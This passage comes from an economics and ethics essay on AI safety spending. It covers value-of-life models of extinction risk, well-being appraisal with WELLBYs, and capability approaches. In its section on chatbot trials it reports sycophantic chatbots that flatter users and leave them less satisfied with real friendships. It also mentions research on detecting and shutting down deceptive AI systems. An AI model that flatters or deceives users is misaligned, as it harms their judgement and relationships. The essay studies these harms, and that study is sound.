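where C is consumption as a multiple of what people need to survive, and θ (theta) is higher for a planner who dislikes risk more. When θ = 2, this simplifies to 1 − 1/C, which never exceeds 1. Suppose consumption is ten times subsistence and would otherwise stay there (an invented case). Satisfaction is already 0.9, so unlimited wealth could raise it by only a ninth, and the planner would refuse any gamble with more than a 10 per cent chance of immediate extinction. When θ is 1 or less, satisfaction has no ceiling and enough growth can outweigh much larger risks.

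By the same formula, a planner with θ = 2 would permanently give up about 8 per cent of consumption to remove a 1 per cent chance of immediate extinction. With θ = 1, the figure is about 2 per cent. Growiec and Prettner prefer values of θ above 1, which fit most studies of how people treat risk, and conclude that the planner would give up a lot of consumption to avoid even a small chance of extinction. If the risk cannot be reduced to zero, the planner may prefer not to develop the technology.

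These figures are not directly comparable with Jones's. Growiec and Prettner calculate what eliminating the risk would be worth, while Jones tries to account for how well safety spending reduces it. Similarly, a patient might be willing to pay $50,000 for a cure and still be right to pay nothing for a drug that doesn't work. Growiec and Prettner's result is therefore an upper limit on a sensible safety budget, and the right budget could be far smaller.

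Valuing life can also favour taking risks with AI. Jones's August slides summarise his earlier work on what one-time chance of extinction people should accept in return for 10 per cent annual growth. With θ = 1 the answer was 33 per cent, and with θ at 2 or 3 it was 2 per cent or less. But if AI also halved death rates by curing diseases such as cancer, even a person with θ = 3 would accept about 25 per cent, because a selfish person cares about their total risk of dying, whatever the cause. A delay that makes AI safer would also lead to more deaths from disease if it postponed cures.

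### Whose lives count

Jones's baseline includes only people alive today, each caring about their own survival. Shulman and Thornley defend that restriction on political grounds in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* Longtermists, who give great weight to future generations, often argue that preventing extinction matters more than almost anything else. Shulman and Thornley object that one prominent version of this argument would require governments to reduce the risk even if that demanded extreme sacrifices from people alive today, a policy no democracy could adopt. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already implies that governments should spend much more to prevent nuclear wars, pandemics and AI disasters.

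The possible benefit of AI safety spending is enormous even if we count only people alive today, so a finance ministry can use the argument without settling any question about people who don't yet exist. But the ministry still needs evidence that a particular programme lowers the risk, and that evidence must be stronger if future people are left out.

One extension of Jones's model uses a country's spending on life-saving foreign aid to estimate how much it values foreign lives. The model divides the country's income between its own consumption, this aid, and AI safety. Because preventing extinction would save about 8 billion people, adding even this modest altruism raises the recommended budget from 1.8 per cent of GDP to about 4 per cent. For a country the size of the United States, valuing each foreign life at a twentieth of a domestic one would produce a similar increase.

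The extension has the advantage of relying on what governments do rather than what they say. But aid budgets also reflect diplomacy and trade, even if the calculation uses only the part meant to save lives, and several have come under pressure. The 4 per cent figure is built on the 1.8 per cent figure, so it is subject to the same doubt about whether the sacrifice lasts one year or ten. The conclusion that altruism roughly doubles the budget is more reliable than either percentage.

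### Cheaper ways to save lives

GiveWell compares the cost-effectiveness of global health programmes, and the charities it recommends save a life for about $5,000. It seems strange to spend up to $10 million per life on AI safety when the same money could save 2,000 people from dying of malaria and other diseases.

However, the $10 million is what Americans would give up for their own safety, whereas the $5,000 is what it costs to save someone else, usually a child in a poor country. A government that spends money only to protect its own citizens will compare AI safety with road barriers and cancer screening, not with malaria nets abroad.

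For a donor who counts every life equally, the comparison is fair. At $5,000 each, $100 billion would save 20 million lives if charities could spend that much without costs rising, which they probably couldn't. To match this, $100 billion of AI safety work would have to lower the chance of extinction by

20 million ÷ 8 billion = 0.25 percentage points.

Jones assumes in his baseline that a reduction of that size costs a year of US GDP, about 300 times as much. If his assumption is right, the donor should choose malaria nets.

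The comparison could favour AI safety for small grants to neglected work. Spending $10 million on global health would save 2,000 lives, so an AI safety grant of that size has to lower the chance of extinction by 1 in 4 million to match that in expected lives saved. A promising method for detecting deception in AI models might do that, but nobody can measure such a small change in the risk. The donor has to choose between a benefit supported by good evidence and one that could be far larger or zero.

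### Several catastrophes at once

The same reasoning applies to disasters besides AI that could kill a large share of humanity, such as engineered pandemics and nuclear war. Paying to prevent all of them is harder to justify than paying to prevent any one. The economists Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck showed in *Averting Catastrophes* (2015) that a society can be right to prevent some disasters and accept others, even when preventing each would pass a cost-benefit test on its own.

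Suppose a society faces three unrelated catastrophes. It would give up 20 per cent of its consumption to remove any one of them while the other two remained, and removing each costs 15 per cent, so each project is worthwhile by itself. But paying for one makes people poorer, so the next payment hurts more, while the benefit of removing another threat does not rise as much. In Martin and Pindyck's model with θ = 2, the society does best to remove two of the catastrophes and leave the third.

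This matters most for budgets as large as the ones Jones considers, and very little for a testing centre that costs $84 million. If a country spent 15.8 per cent of GDP on AI, it would have to recalculate its budgets for pandemics and nuclear war from a lower standard of living.

The value of reducing one threat also depends on the others. Someone who survives AI but dies in a nuclear war a few years later has gained only those years, so a high risk of war makes AI safety worth less. Jones could include such risks by lowering β, but he expects the effect to be small because he thinks the other risks are small.

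### Guessing what the money would achieve

Nobody knows how much a dollar of safety spending lowers the chance of extinction. In his simulations, Jones assumes that spending a year's GDP would eliminate between 0 and 99 per cent of the removable risk, with every value in that range equally likely. This is a fair way to represent the uncertainty, but the average budget of 8.1 per cent depends on the range he chose. A range of 0 to 20 per cent would have produced a lower average.

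The size of the risk is also uncertain. Lashkari lists several biases that could affect surveys of AI researchers, including overconfidence and how questions are framed, and quotes critics who think the main survey was written from the perspective of people already worried about extinction. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) questions an earlier step in the argument. It points out that this research assumes a superintelligent AI with the wrong goals would harm people, without asking whether the AI would have an incentive to harm or help them.

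Uncertainty can favour spending more. As Lashkari notes, people may dislike not knowing the odds and plan for the worst plausible estimate. If estimates of the risk ran from 0.1 to 10 per cent, such a person would budget for 10 per cent. Spending something now may also buy valuable information. A $50 million study that showed whether a method works could prevent a $10 billion mistake, whether that meant funding a method that fails or rejecting one that works.

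A small field may also be unable to use the money well. IFP allows about $350,000 a year for each technical employee at CAISI. At that rate, 1 per cent of US GDP would employ almost 900,000 people, far more than the number of experienced AI safety researchers. A sudden increase in funding could raise salaries, support weak projects and attract companies that relabel ordinary product development as safety work. It could even increase the danger if some of the research made AI more capable. Jones's formula doesn't account for these problems because it assumes that each dollar is equally effective however fast the budget grows.

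Part of the answer is to raise spending gradually, starting with training and equipment. The objection also has less force if "spending" includes income that people give up, as it does in the comparison with Covid-19. Most of the 4 per cent of GDP that Americans lost in the pandemic was forgone output rather than money spent. A country could likewise give up 1 per cent of GDP by delaying a profitable AI system, without hiring any researchers. A large sacrifice is therefore feasible, but a delay would be worth its cost only if it made people safer.

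### From small personal risks to extinction

The $10 million figure is based on the choices of people who accept small risks to themselves. Applying it to AI requires two large extrapolations, from a risk of perhaps 1 in 10,000 to one of 1 in 100, and from one person's death to everyone's.

Going from a small risk to a larger one is the easier step to deal with. Someone who would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 risk may be unable to find $100,000 to avoid a risk a hundred times greater. Jones allows for this by making each further dollar harder to give up as consumption falls. This is one reason his full model gives 15.8 per cent in the baseline, while a simpler approximation gives 40 per cent.

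Moving from one death to everyone's is harder. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, points out that Jones has to treat extinction as the sum of all the individual deaths. Society's actual spending suggests that it values preventing extinction less than that. Chevalier tests the point with asteroids, which can also threaten everyone and which a single country can help to deflect. She estimates that US spending on planetary defence, which she puts generously at $3 billion, halved a yearly risk of about 2.4 in a million that an asteroid would devastate the country. Over ten years, that lowers the chance by 12 in a million, which means about 4,000 fewer expected deaths in a population of 340 million. So

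$3 billion ÷ 4,000 ≈ $0.75 million per life,

a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones uses for a life ten years from now.

Low spending on asteroid defence is better evidence of what governments will pay than of how much people value survival. In a survey Chevalier cites, only 9 per cent of Americans thought that NASA should not work on asteroid defence. She suggests that voters may find it hard to judge tiny probabilities and so put little pressure on Congress. Each country can also rely on others to pay, and hardly any country outside the United States and Europe spends a meaningful amount. Free-riding would probably be worse with AI. If one country held back its own development for safety, others could profit by moving ahead, and some might even increase the danger as a way of bargaining.

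Growiec and Prettner give a reason to value extinction at more than the sum of individual deaths. The species can survive many people taking dangerous jobs, since those who die may leave children behind, but it cannot survive losing a gamble that involves everybody. They cite research suggesting that evolution should have made people more averse to risks shared by the whole group than to equal risks that individuals face separately. A parent might accept a 1 per cent risk of death to earn more for her family, but this would make no sense if her family shared the risk.

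The $10 million figure could therefore be too high or too low for extinction, and more careful studies of wages would not show which. Jones's range of $5 million to $15 million covers uncertainty about individual risks, but not about extinction.

### Moral objections to pricing life

Any limited safety budget leaves some deaths unprevented, whether or not anyone puts a monetary value on life. An explicit value at least allows voters to see and challenge the choice. Many people find such values offensive, partly because of the name "value of a statistical life", but a value of $10 million does not mean that anyone may kill a person for that sum.

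A stronger objection is that the method gives more weight to the lives of the rich, because willingness to pay rises with income. Chevalier notes that estimates for Europe are about half those for the United States. US agencies avoid the problem at home by using one figure for everyone, but extinction would be global. If each country used its own figure, a safety measure could look worthwhile in the United States and wasteful in Bangladesh, though it would prevent the same number of deaths per million people in both. A single world figure would treat people equally, but somebody would have to choose it on moral grounds, because no market sets one.

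Consent raises another difficulty. Workers in the wage studies chose dangerous jobs and receive extra pay for the risk, but most people never agreed to a race to build advanced AI and will get no compensation for the danger. Asking how much they would pay to be safe assumes that they should have to pay for safety. Asking how much a company would have to pay them to accept the risk would often produce a higher figure, because people can demand more money than they have, and some would refuse any sum. The usual figure may therefore understate what people are owed when a risk is imposed on them. It remains useful for dividing a public budget, but it is a poor guide to which risks companies may impose on people without their consent.

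### A total without a list of measures

The variable x in Jones's model stands for all safety spending, so $1 billion for alignment research counts the same as $1 billion for biological defence or for delaying a release. In his August slides, Jones leaves open which measures would work. He asks whether it would be better to slow down and do safety research or to concentrate on narrower AI, such as systems for medical research, and whether governments should tax AI chips to pay for the safety research.

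Lashkari doubts that safety can have a separate budget, because most proposals for reducing the risk would also change how companies develop AI. If a testing requirement delays a system by six months, the cost includes the system's lost benefits, which x does not include. He also mentions catastrophes that people survive, such as mass unemployment or a permanent concentration of power. The value of a statistical life does not measure the benefit of preventing these.

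A funder can still use the value of life to compare individual measures, by estimating how many deaths each would prevent per dollar. Biological defence looks attractive on that basis, because it would probably also save lives in natural outbreaks. Training a chatbot to have brand-friendly manners would get no funding, because it wouldn't prevent deaths.

The ranking of safety projects depends on whose deaths the funder counts. Suppose making AI tools in American hospitals more reliable would cost $1 billion and prevent 5,000 deaths, while research on shutting down a deceptive AI system would cost the same and lower the chance of extinction by 1 in 100,000. The research would prevent 3,400 expected deaths in the United States and 80,000 worldwide. A US agency that counted only Americans would fund the hospitals first, while a foundation that counted everyone would fund the research first.

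## Well-being as the purpose of safety spending

A budget based on deaths avoided gives no weight to harm that people survive. If a chatbot slowly draws a million users away from their friends, hardly any of them will die of it, and national output may even rise. Someone who values well-being for its own sake would still pay to prevent it, because well-being means how well a person's life goes for them.

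### Satisfaction, feeling and flourishing

Researchers measure well-being in several ways, which can give different results. Life satisfaction is a person's overall judgement of their life. The UK's Office for National Statistics measures it by asking people, "Overall, how satisfied are you with your life nowadays?", on a scale from 0 to 10. Momentary feeling is how happy or anxious someone is at a particular time. According to HM Treasury's *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021), questions about momentary feeling can pick up the effect of a museum visit, while life satisfaction is better for measuring lasting changes such as losing a job.

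Mood and life satisfaction can differ. A new parent might feel exhausted all week and still rate her life 9 out of 10. Flourishing is broader than both, and usually includes health, relationships and a sense of purpose as well as happiness. Someone who uses a flattering chatbot might enjoy every conversation while his friendships weaken, and a survey of his mood would not detect this.

### Why income is not enough

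The argument for judging safety spending by well-being has three premises:

1. Income matters because it makes people's lives go better.
2. AI can raise income while making some lives worse.
3. Safety spending can prevent some of that harm.

If all three premises are true, a government that looks only at income will spend too little on some kinds of safety. The first premise has good support. HM Treasury's review of the research finds that extra income improves life less and less as people get richer, and that health, relationships and work also matter a great deal. *The Green Book (2026)*, the latest edition of the UK government's appraisal manual, adds that unemployed people are less happy than people in work, even after allowing for their lower income. So if an AI system took someone's job and the company kept paying her full wage, her life would probably still get worse.

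An economist might object to the second premise by arguing that people stop using products that are bad for them. Ruan (2026) answers in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* that an AI system can become very good at satisfying wants that it helped to create. HM Treasury also notes that people predict their own happiness badly. If that is true of chatbots, willingness to pay will overstate their value. Experiments are needed to determine whether chatbots make people's lives worse.

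### The price of a year of satisfaction

British officials can compare well-being with costs using the well-being-adjusted life year, or WELLBY. One WELLBY is a change of one point in one person's life satisfaction, on a scale of 0 to 10, for one year. HM Treasury values it at £13,000 in 2019 prices, with a range of £10,000 to £16,000.

The low figure is meant to match the value the government already puts on a year of good health. The high one comes from academic estimates of willingness to pay for life satisfaction, according to the UK government's *Wellbeing guidance for appraisal background paper reviewing methods and approaches*. The WELLBY still relies on willingness to pay, but officials use the same average for everyone, so satisfaction counts equally for rich and poor people.

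The official value of £13,000 has not changed since 2021, so analysts have to adjust it to current prices themselves. State of Life's *Social impact made simpler* (2024) put it at £15,300 after inflation. When an MP asked about updating the guidance in June 2026, Rachel Reeves, then Chancellor, pointed to the existing version (Hansard, *Green Book Wellbeing Guidance*, 2026).

Suppose a £10 million programme helps 20,000 people who use chatbots compulsively to cut back. Their life satisfaction rises by 0.3 points for six months, compared with similar people outside the programme. The benefit is

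20,000 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 3,000 WELLBYs,

3,000 × £13,000 = £39 million.

With the official range, the benefit is between £30 million and £48 million. At £13,000 per WELLBY, the programme breaks even if satisfaction rises by about 0.08 points.

But 0.3 points is a lot to hope for. HM Treasury describes a study for the company Anglian Water that found water flooding inside the home lowered life satisfaction by about 0.27 points. If the chatbot programme achieved only 0.05 points, its benefit would be £6.5 million and it would fail the test.

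Even if the chatbot programme passes the test, other programmes may improve well-being more for the same money. At 0.3 points, the chatbot programme costs about £3,300 per WELLBY. In an invented example, HM Treasury compares two support programmes for patients that cost about £3,200 and £1,000 per WELLBY. A department that cared only about well-being would fund the £1,000 programme before the chatbot programme.

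### What the trials found

HM Treasury has most confidence in well-designed randomised trials, and researchers have now run a few on chatbots. All of them are short.

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, each combining one of three ways of talking (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) with one of three kinds of conversation (free choice, personal or impersonal). Four of the eleven authors worked at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

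Loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, and people socialised slightly less. Every group used a chatbot, so either change could have come from holidays or the season. For the same amount of use, people in the voice groups ended up a little less lonely and less dependent on the chatbot than people who typed, but this advantage faded with longer use. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than conversations on topics they chose, but less dependent on the chatbot.

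More worryingly, people who spent longer with the chatbot each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after allowing for how they were at the start. But they chose how long to talk, so someone whose relationship broke down in the second week might have become lonelier and talked more as a result. Participants also averaged only 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged less than half an hour, so the trial is a poor guide to how chatbots affect people who talk to them for hours.

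Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, tested the effects of chatbot sycophancy, the tendency to affirm whatever a user thinks, which AI companies control. The researchers randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, one that challenged them, or none. The chatbot groups had 12 conversations in three weeks about personal matters such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

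| Outcome | Sycophantic chatbot | Neutral chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with real-world social interactions (7-point scale) | 5.51 | 5.70 |
| How much more people felt understood by other people than by the chatbot | 0.13 points | 0.56 points |
| Time spent with other people | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Emotional well-being | No significant difference | No significant difference |

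People in the sycophantic group spent as much time with others as before but enjoyed it slightly less, apparently because they felt almost as well understood by the chatbot as by their friends. Satisfaction was an exploratory measure, not one of the trial's main outcomes. Ibrahim and colleagues also chose situations in which flattery was likely to do harm. Their main results compare one chatbot with another, so they show that design matters, not that people would be better off without chatbots.

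*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) addresses that question more directly. For three weeks, one group talked to a companion chatbot for at least ten minutes a day while the other played word games. The chatbot had no significant effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. Its users reported a stronger desire to connect with others after one and two weeks, which could mean that the chatbot either encouraged them to be sociable or left them wanting company.

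*Living with AI Companions* (2026) is more pessimistic, but it surveyed users of social chatbots twice rather than running a trial. Heavier users spent less time with people in person and had lower well-being, even after allowing for their well-being in the first survey. However, once the analysis included current use, earlier use had no link with later well-being. Unhappy people may have been turning to chatbots, rather than chatbots making them unhappy.

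The evidence so far gives some reason to worry about sycophancy and heavy use, but little reason to think that a few minutes of use a day does much harm. Neither Fang nor Ibrahim measured life satisfaction as a main outcome, so a department calculating WELLBYs would have to guess how a fall of 0.19 points in social satisfaction affects overall life satisfaction.

Longer trials would help, but some important effects may be too small for any trial to detect. If chatbots lowered the life satisfaction of 10 million people by 0.01 points, the loss would be 100,000 WELLBYs a year, worth £1.3 billion. If scores have a standard deviation of about 2 points, a simple trial would need around 640,000 people in each group to detect the change reliably.

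### Return on Flourishing

A single score can also hide a loss in one part of life behind a gain in another. Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026) propose in *Optimising for Flourishing* to measure six dimensions instead: physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary well-being. Spiritual well-being includes meaning and hope, with or without religion, and planetary well-being is the health of the natural world. Their method combines survey answers with records such as sickness absence and air quality.

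They multiply each dimension by a weight, with the six weights adding up to 1, and add the results to get total flourishing, F. Then

Return on Flourishing = ΔF ÷ C,

where ΔF is the change in flourishing and C is the cost.

The choice of weights can determine whether flourishing rises or falls. Suppose a companion chatbot raises its users' emotional well-being by 6 points out of 100, lowers their relational well-being by 4 and changes nothing else. With equal weights, flourishing rises by (6 − 4) ÷ 6, or about 0.3 points. If relationships have a weight of 0.3 and emotions 0.1, it falls by 0.6. Ruan and colleagues acknowledge that they have not calibrated the weights against evidence or tested the framework in a field trial.

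Their main safeguard is a rule that a gain in one dimension cannot excuse a serious loss in another. They would normally approve an AI project only if it met five conditions:

- Flourishing rises compared with what would have happened otherwise.
- No important dimension falls below a threshold agreed in advance.
- No group suffers an unacceptable loss.
- The result holds up under other reasonable weights and measures.
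- The project does at least as well as the feasible alternatives.

In their hypothetical example, a company uses AI to change 2,000 jobs. Output rises by 15 per cent and errors fall by 12 per cent, but the workers lose autonomy, security and contact with colleagues. This would count as a success in an ordinary business case. Under the rule, the company would have to redesign the jobs, perhaps by guaranteeing retraining or giving workers a say in how they use the AI, and then measure again.

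The rule is the most useful part of the proposal, because it would catch the pattern Ibrahim and colleagues found, where mood held steady while satisfaction with other people fell. The formula is weaker because any gain in flourishing gives a positive return, however much it costs. A £1 billion project that improved life very slightly would meet the first condition, and only the comparison with alternatives would rule it out. A WELLBY has a monetary value, so a finance ministry can at least judge when a benefit is too small to justify its cost.

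### What a well-being budget would buy

A funder who cared most about well-being would start with research on dependence, particularly long trials that include people who don't use chatbots at all. Ruan and colleagues make such trials their first priority.

Sycophancy would come next, and it is probably best tackled in the AI model. In another study, Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three kinds of chatbot without labels. The sycophantic one was the chatbot that 54.6 per cent most wanted to keep talking to, mainly because they felt it understood them best and found it easy to talk to. Offering users a choice of styles would therefore do little good. A technical fix may not be difficult, since the researchers made their neutral chatbot partly by running each answer through the model again to remove affirming language. But a company that did this could lose customers to a more flattering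 rival, which is a good reason for public money or regulation.

The largest gap in the evidence is on children's use of chatbots. Ibrahim and colleagues cite a survey in which 12 per cent of American teenagers used chatbots for personal support, but their own participants were adults, and the average age in Fang's trial was about 40. Britain's main survey of life satisfaction starts at age 16, so researchers would need other measures for younger children, such as the Good Childhood Index, which covers family, friends and school and is suitable from age eight.

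Some large AI safety funders already pay for this kind of work. The UK's AI Security Institute funded Ibrahim, and one of her co-authors works there. Another co-author has grants from Schmidt Sciences and Coefficient Giving. The acknowledgements don't give the funders' reasons, so it is hard to tell whether well-being is their reason. The institute could equally be interested in how AI influences people's judgement.

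The UK government has made the clearest formal commitment to well-being. Its departments must follow the Green Book when they propose significant spending, and the 2026 edition defines social value as everything that affects the well-being of UK residents. Ministers have nevertheless defended the institute's budget mainly on grounds of security and growth.

### Getting used to a worse life

People adapt to many changes, good and bad. HM Treasury cites research in which the effects of promotion and divorce faded with time. If dependent users got used to having fewer friends, their satisfaction might recover, and a programme to help them would look like poor value. Amartya Sen objects to judging lives by satisfaction partly for this reason.

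But adaptation is often incomplete. Unemployed people stay less satisfied for as long as they are out of work, and people don't seem to get used to noise. Surveys that followed chatbot users for several years could show whether those who become dependent regain their satisfaction, as people tend to after divorce, or stay less satisfied, as unemployed people do. If they did recover completely, better surveys would not support the argument, and a funder who still thought something had gone wrong would need a different account of what makes a life good.

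### A target that rewards flattery

Any measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to manipulate it. If a regulator rewarded companies whose users said they felt better after a conversation, it would be rewarding them for flattering people. In Ibrahim's trial, the sycophantic chatbot scored higher than the neutral one on that question, and users also rated it more helpful.

Independent researchers could make manipulation harder by surveying users outside the product, weeks after they use it, and asking about their friends as well as their mood. Behavioural records would be of limited help because they can be ambiguous. Ruan and colleagues point out that greater use of mental health services could mean that more people are ill or that more are getting help. A funder can also limit manipulation by using well-being measures to choose research projects but not to set companies' bonuses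 or AI systems' training goals.

### Who decides what a good life is

Officials who fund well-being may end up promoting their own idea of it. This is a serious problem for a measure that includes spiritual well-being, because someone has to decide how much hope or inner peace is worth compared with a pay rise. Ruan and colleagues want the public to help set the weights, but a majority could still impose its values on everyone else.

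Life satisfaction is less open to this objection, because people judge their own lives by their own standards. Even so, an adult who prefers a flattering chatbot to a frank friend may resent a government programme to change his mind. However, in a separate study by Ibrahim and colleagues, participants considered emotional support and reassurance much more important when they came from someone close than from AI. A government can pay for research and publish the results without overruling anyone's choice. Restrictions need a stronger justification, which is easier to give for children than for adults.

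### Disasters that surveys cannot foresee

Surveys record how people feel about what has already happened. HM Treasury warns that these surveys are poorly suited to valuing small changes in probability, such as a minor improvement in road safety, because a driver whose risk of death falls by 1 in 100,000 feels no happier. For the same reason, research on shutting down a deceptive AI system would have no effect on anyone's life satisfaction this year.

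Ruan and colleagues suggest that a decline in flourishing could be a warning sign long before a catastrophic failure. That may be true of harm that builds up slowly, such as isolation. But a hidden flaw in an AI system running a power grid would not lower people's satisfaction until the system failed.

An analyst can still include a catastrophe by calculating the well-being it would destroy. Suppose the average person in Britain has 40 years left at a life satisfaction of 7, and a score of 0 is no better than being dead. Each death would then mean a loss of 280 WELLBYs, worth about £3.6 million before discounting. For 70 million people, lowering the chance of extinction by 1 in 100,000 would be worth about £2.5 billion. If a score of 2 is already no better than being dead, the figure falls to £1.8 billion.

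So concern for well-being can justify spending on extinction risk as well as on chatbots. But the surveys provide only the satisfaction score of 7. The analyst still has to estimate how much the research lowers the risk, and has no better evidence for that than an analyst who counts deaths.

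## Human capability as the purpose of safety spending

Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum judge lives by human capability, meaning what a person is really able to do and be, and not by satisfaction alone. They do this partly because people can get used to having fewer choices. A funder who agreed would pay to stop AI from closing off people's options, even if those people were content and national output was rising.

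### What people have and what they can do

Sen introduced the idea in a 1979 lecture, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen’s Capability Approach*. He described a man who cannot walk but is cheerful and has as much money as anyone else. Someone who looked only at his income or his happiness would see no reason to help him. Sen concluded that both measures leave out whether people can do certain basic things, such as moving about, eating properly and taking part in community life.

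Amartya Sen's capability approach separates resources, such as money or a bicycle, from "functionings", the things a person does or is, such as travelling to work or being well nourished. Human capability is the range of functionings a person could choose. Ratti and Graves (2025), in *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics*, give the standard example of two people who are not eating, one because he is fasting and the other because she has no food. Both lack nourishment, but only he could choose to eat. They call whatever lets a person turn a resource into a real option a "conversion factor". Cycle paths are one such factor, and they make a bicycle more useful in the Netherlands than in a desert.

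Suppose two women in the same city each earn £30,000 a year. One takes the bus wherever she likes. The other uses a wheelchair, and because the buses have no ramps she spends £4,000 a year on taxis to work and seldom goes out in the evening. A pay rise would help her a little, but ramps would help more, and she can't buy those herself.

AI tools can create the same kind of inequality. Suppose two warehouses use identical AI software to assign shifts and score each worker's speed. In the first, workers can turn down a shift or ask a manager to correct a score. In the second, the software's decision is final. One worker from each warehouse has had the same shifts and pay this year, and both rate their lives 7 out of 10. But if a broken conveyor belt slows them down and the software lowers their scores, the first worker can get her score corrected, while the second may lose his job.

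OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, helped to fund a $60 million study of 3,000 lower-income Americans, about a third of whom received $1,000 a month for three years while the rest received $50 a month. Observer's *How A.I.’s Most Powerful Backers Are Preparing for Its Consequences* (2026) reports that the larger payments gave people more freedom in decisions about work and housing, but did not solve problems such as chronic illness or unaffordable homes. A government that only compensated people who lost work to AI would probably leave similar problems unsolved.

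### Why protecting human capability might need public money

The argument for spending begins with what a society owes its members. Nussbaum (2003), in *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements*, starts from the idea of a life worthy of human dignity and defends a list of ten central human capabilities: life; bodily health; bodily integrity; senses, imagination and thought; emotions; practical reason; affiliation with other people; relations with other species; play; and control over one's environment. In her view, a society that leaves some citizens below a threshold for any of these is not fully just, however rich it is.

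People who disagree about what makes a good life may doubt that they owe each other all this. In *Beneficent Intelligence*, London and Heidari (2023) answer that everyone has an interest in being able to form, pursue and revise their own life plan. A monk and a stockbroker, for example, both need health, some education and freedom from violence to do so.

The next premise is that AI can take human capabilities away even when output and satisfaction rise. The part about output is easy to support. Ratti and Graves discuss a widely used American algorithm that rated Black patients as healthier than equally sick white patients. It used past health spending as a stand-in for illness, which works only for people who can get care. The algorithm looked fair as a predictor of spending, so a hospital that cared only about costs might have considered it a success.

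Siapka (2026), in *AI as threat or friend to workers?*, describes a similar problem in the workplace. Automation can replace dangerous or dehumanising tasks, or it can make the remaining work more gruelling by raising targets. Productivity may rise either way. Unlike post-growth economists, she accepts growth as a policy goal, but she wants governments to judge it by how much it expands what people can do.

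The part about satisfaction relies more on analogy. Sen found that women often adjust their preferences to second-class status, so asking how satisfied they are can make injustice look acceptable. Workers who have never had a manager they could appeal to might similarly stop expecting one.

The last premise is that public money should bring people up to the threshold. Nussbaum argues that protecting an entitlement takes practical support as well as freedom from government interference. In Ethos' *Interview with Martha C Nussbaum* (2007), she describes a human capability as a combination of a person's own development and outside opportunity. The warehouse worker would need to understand his score well enough to spot the mistake, and he would need someone with the power to correct it.

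However, a duty to protect people doesn't always require much spending. New York now requires fashion workers' consent before anyone makes a digital replica of them, according to the Associated Press' *A civil rights lawyer will lead the billionaire eBay founder's philanthropy* (2026). The law lets these workers refuse, and the companies that want the replicas bear most of the cost. The case for public money is stronger when people never chose the AI system and may not know about it, such as patients ranked by an algorithm or job applicants filtered out by one. They can't protect themselves by buying a better product.

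### Telling a real benefit from a trivial one

London and Heidari turn the approach into a mathematical model of how an AI system affects one person. They write what she achieves as

b = f(x; s, c)

- b is her functionings, what she ends up doing and being.
- x is her resources, including any AI system available to her.
- s is the society she lives in, including its infrastructure and customs.
- c is her own characteristics, such as her eyesight or ability to read.
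- f is how she chooses to use what she has.

In the short run she can choose x (within her means) and f but cannot change s or c. Her freedom, Q, is the set of all combinations of functionings she could reach. Her "real freedom", Q*, is the part of Q that keeps her above the threshold for every basic human capability.

An AI system must meet two conditions to be morally permissible. First, a person who could live above the threshold before the system arrived must still be able to do so afterwards. Second, for each of the lives she considers best, she must still have an option that is at least as good by her own values.

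An invented example illustrates the second condition. A nurse cares about her career and her family. One working pattern scores 8 out of 10 for her career and 4 for her family, and another scores 5 and 8. Neither is better on both counts, so both are among her best options. Her hospital then brings in AI scheduling, which improves the first pattern to 9 and 5 but eliminates the second. Her highest total rises from 13 to 14, so the change would count as progress if the scores were simply added. But it fails London and Heidari's condition because none of her remaining options is as good for her family life as the pattern she lost. London and Heidari don't add up the scores because they don't assume that people can measure everything they value on one scale.

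They also distinguish "weak" benefits from "meaningful" ones. A smart speaker that plays music without a phone gives most people only a weak benefit. A meaningful benefit either strengthens a basic human capability or helps someone carry out her own plans. An AI system that helped a man with a failing memory plan meals, shop within his budget and keep cooking for friends could do both. A funder who accepted this distinction would not let many small conveniences excuse the loss of something basic.

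The model also identifies five ways in which an AI system can wrong people:

- Unjustified paternalism restricts someone for her own good without respecting her values. A son who worries about his mother's safety might install a monitor in her home, although she cares more about privacy.
- Coercion uses force or threats. A recruitment site that everyone depends on could demand private information and lock out anyone who refuses.
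- Deception controls what someone knows. A chatbot that seems to have feelings may lead a lonely user to reveal secrets.
- Exploitation steers someone's behaviour for another party's material gain. A social media company can profit from keeping people online when this harms their health.
- Domination is the power to make someone serve another's goals whatever her own values are. Whoever decides which political information people see may have such power, even without making money from it.

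None of these requires a malfunction. The monitor in the mother's home may work perfectly, and a test of its accuracy would miss the problem. A safety budget based on human capability would therefore pay for more than reliability testing.

Ratti and Graves propose audits that could find such problems before release. Their example is an imaginary AI tool that uses medical records to decide which people with diabetes should receive healthy meals at home. First, the developers document how they built the tool. Software then searches the documents for places where the design depends on assumptions about people's circumstances. Ethicists or social scientists study the results, then meet the developers to discuss changes.

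Such an audit might reveal that the company assumed every patient had a freezer and a microwave. It might also reveal that the developers left out scanned paper records because the records had many gaps, which excluded patients from poorer areas. These faults are specific enough to correct. Ratti and Graves have not tried the procedure on a real product, so its cost and success rate are unknown.

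### Rights that people can use

Nussbaum sees her list of capabilities as close to human rights, but thinks capability is a better test of whether people have those rights in practice. A woman may have the legal right to vote and still be unable to use it because she faces violence if she leaves home. Similarly, a borrower's right to challenge an automated refusal is of little use if she can't find out that a computer made the decision.

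Her approach also covers harm by private companies. She points out that the US Constitution mostly lists what government may not do, which leaves it unclear whether a company can violate someone's fundamental rights. This gap matters for AI because companies build and run most AI systems. She prefers India's approach, in which constitutional amendments guarantee women a third of the seats on village councils.

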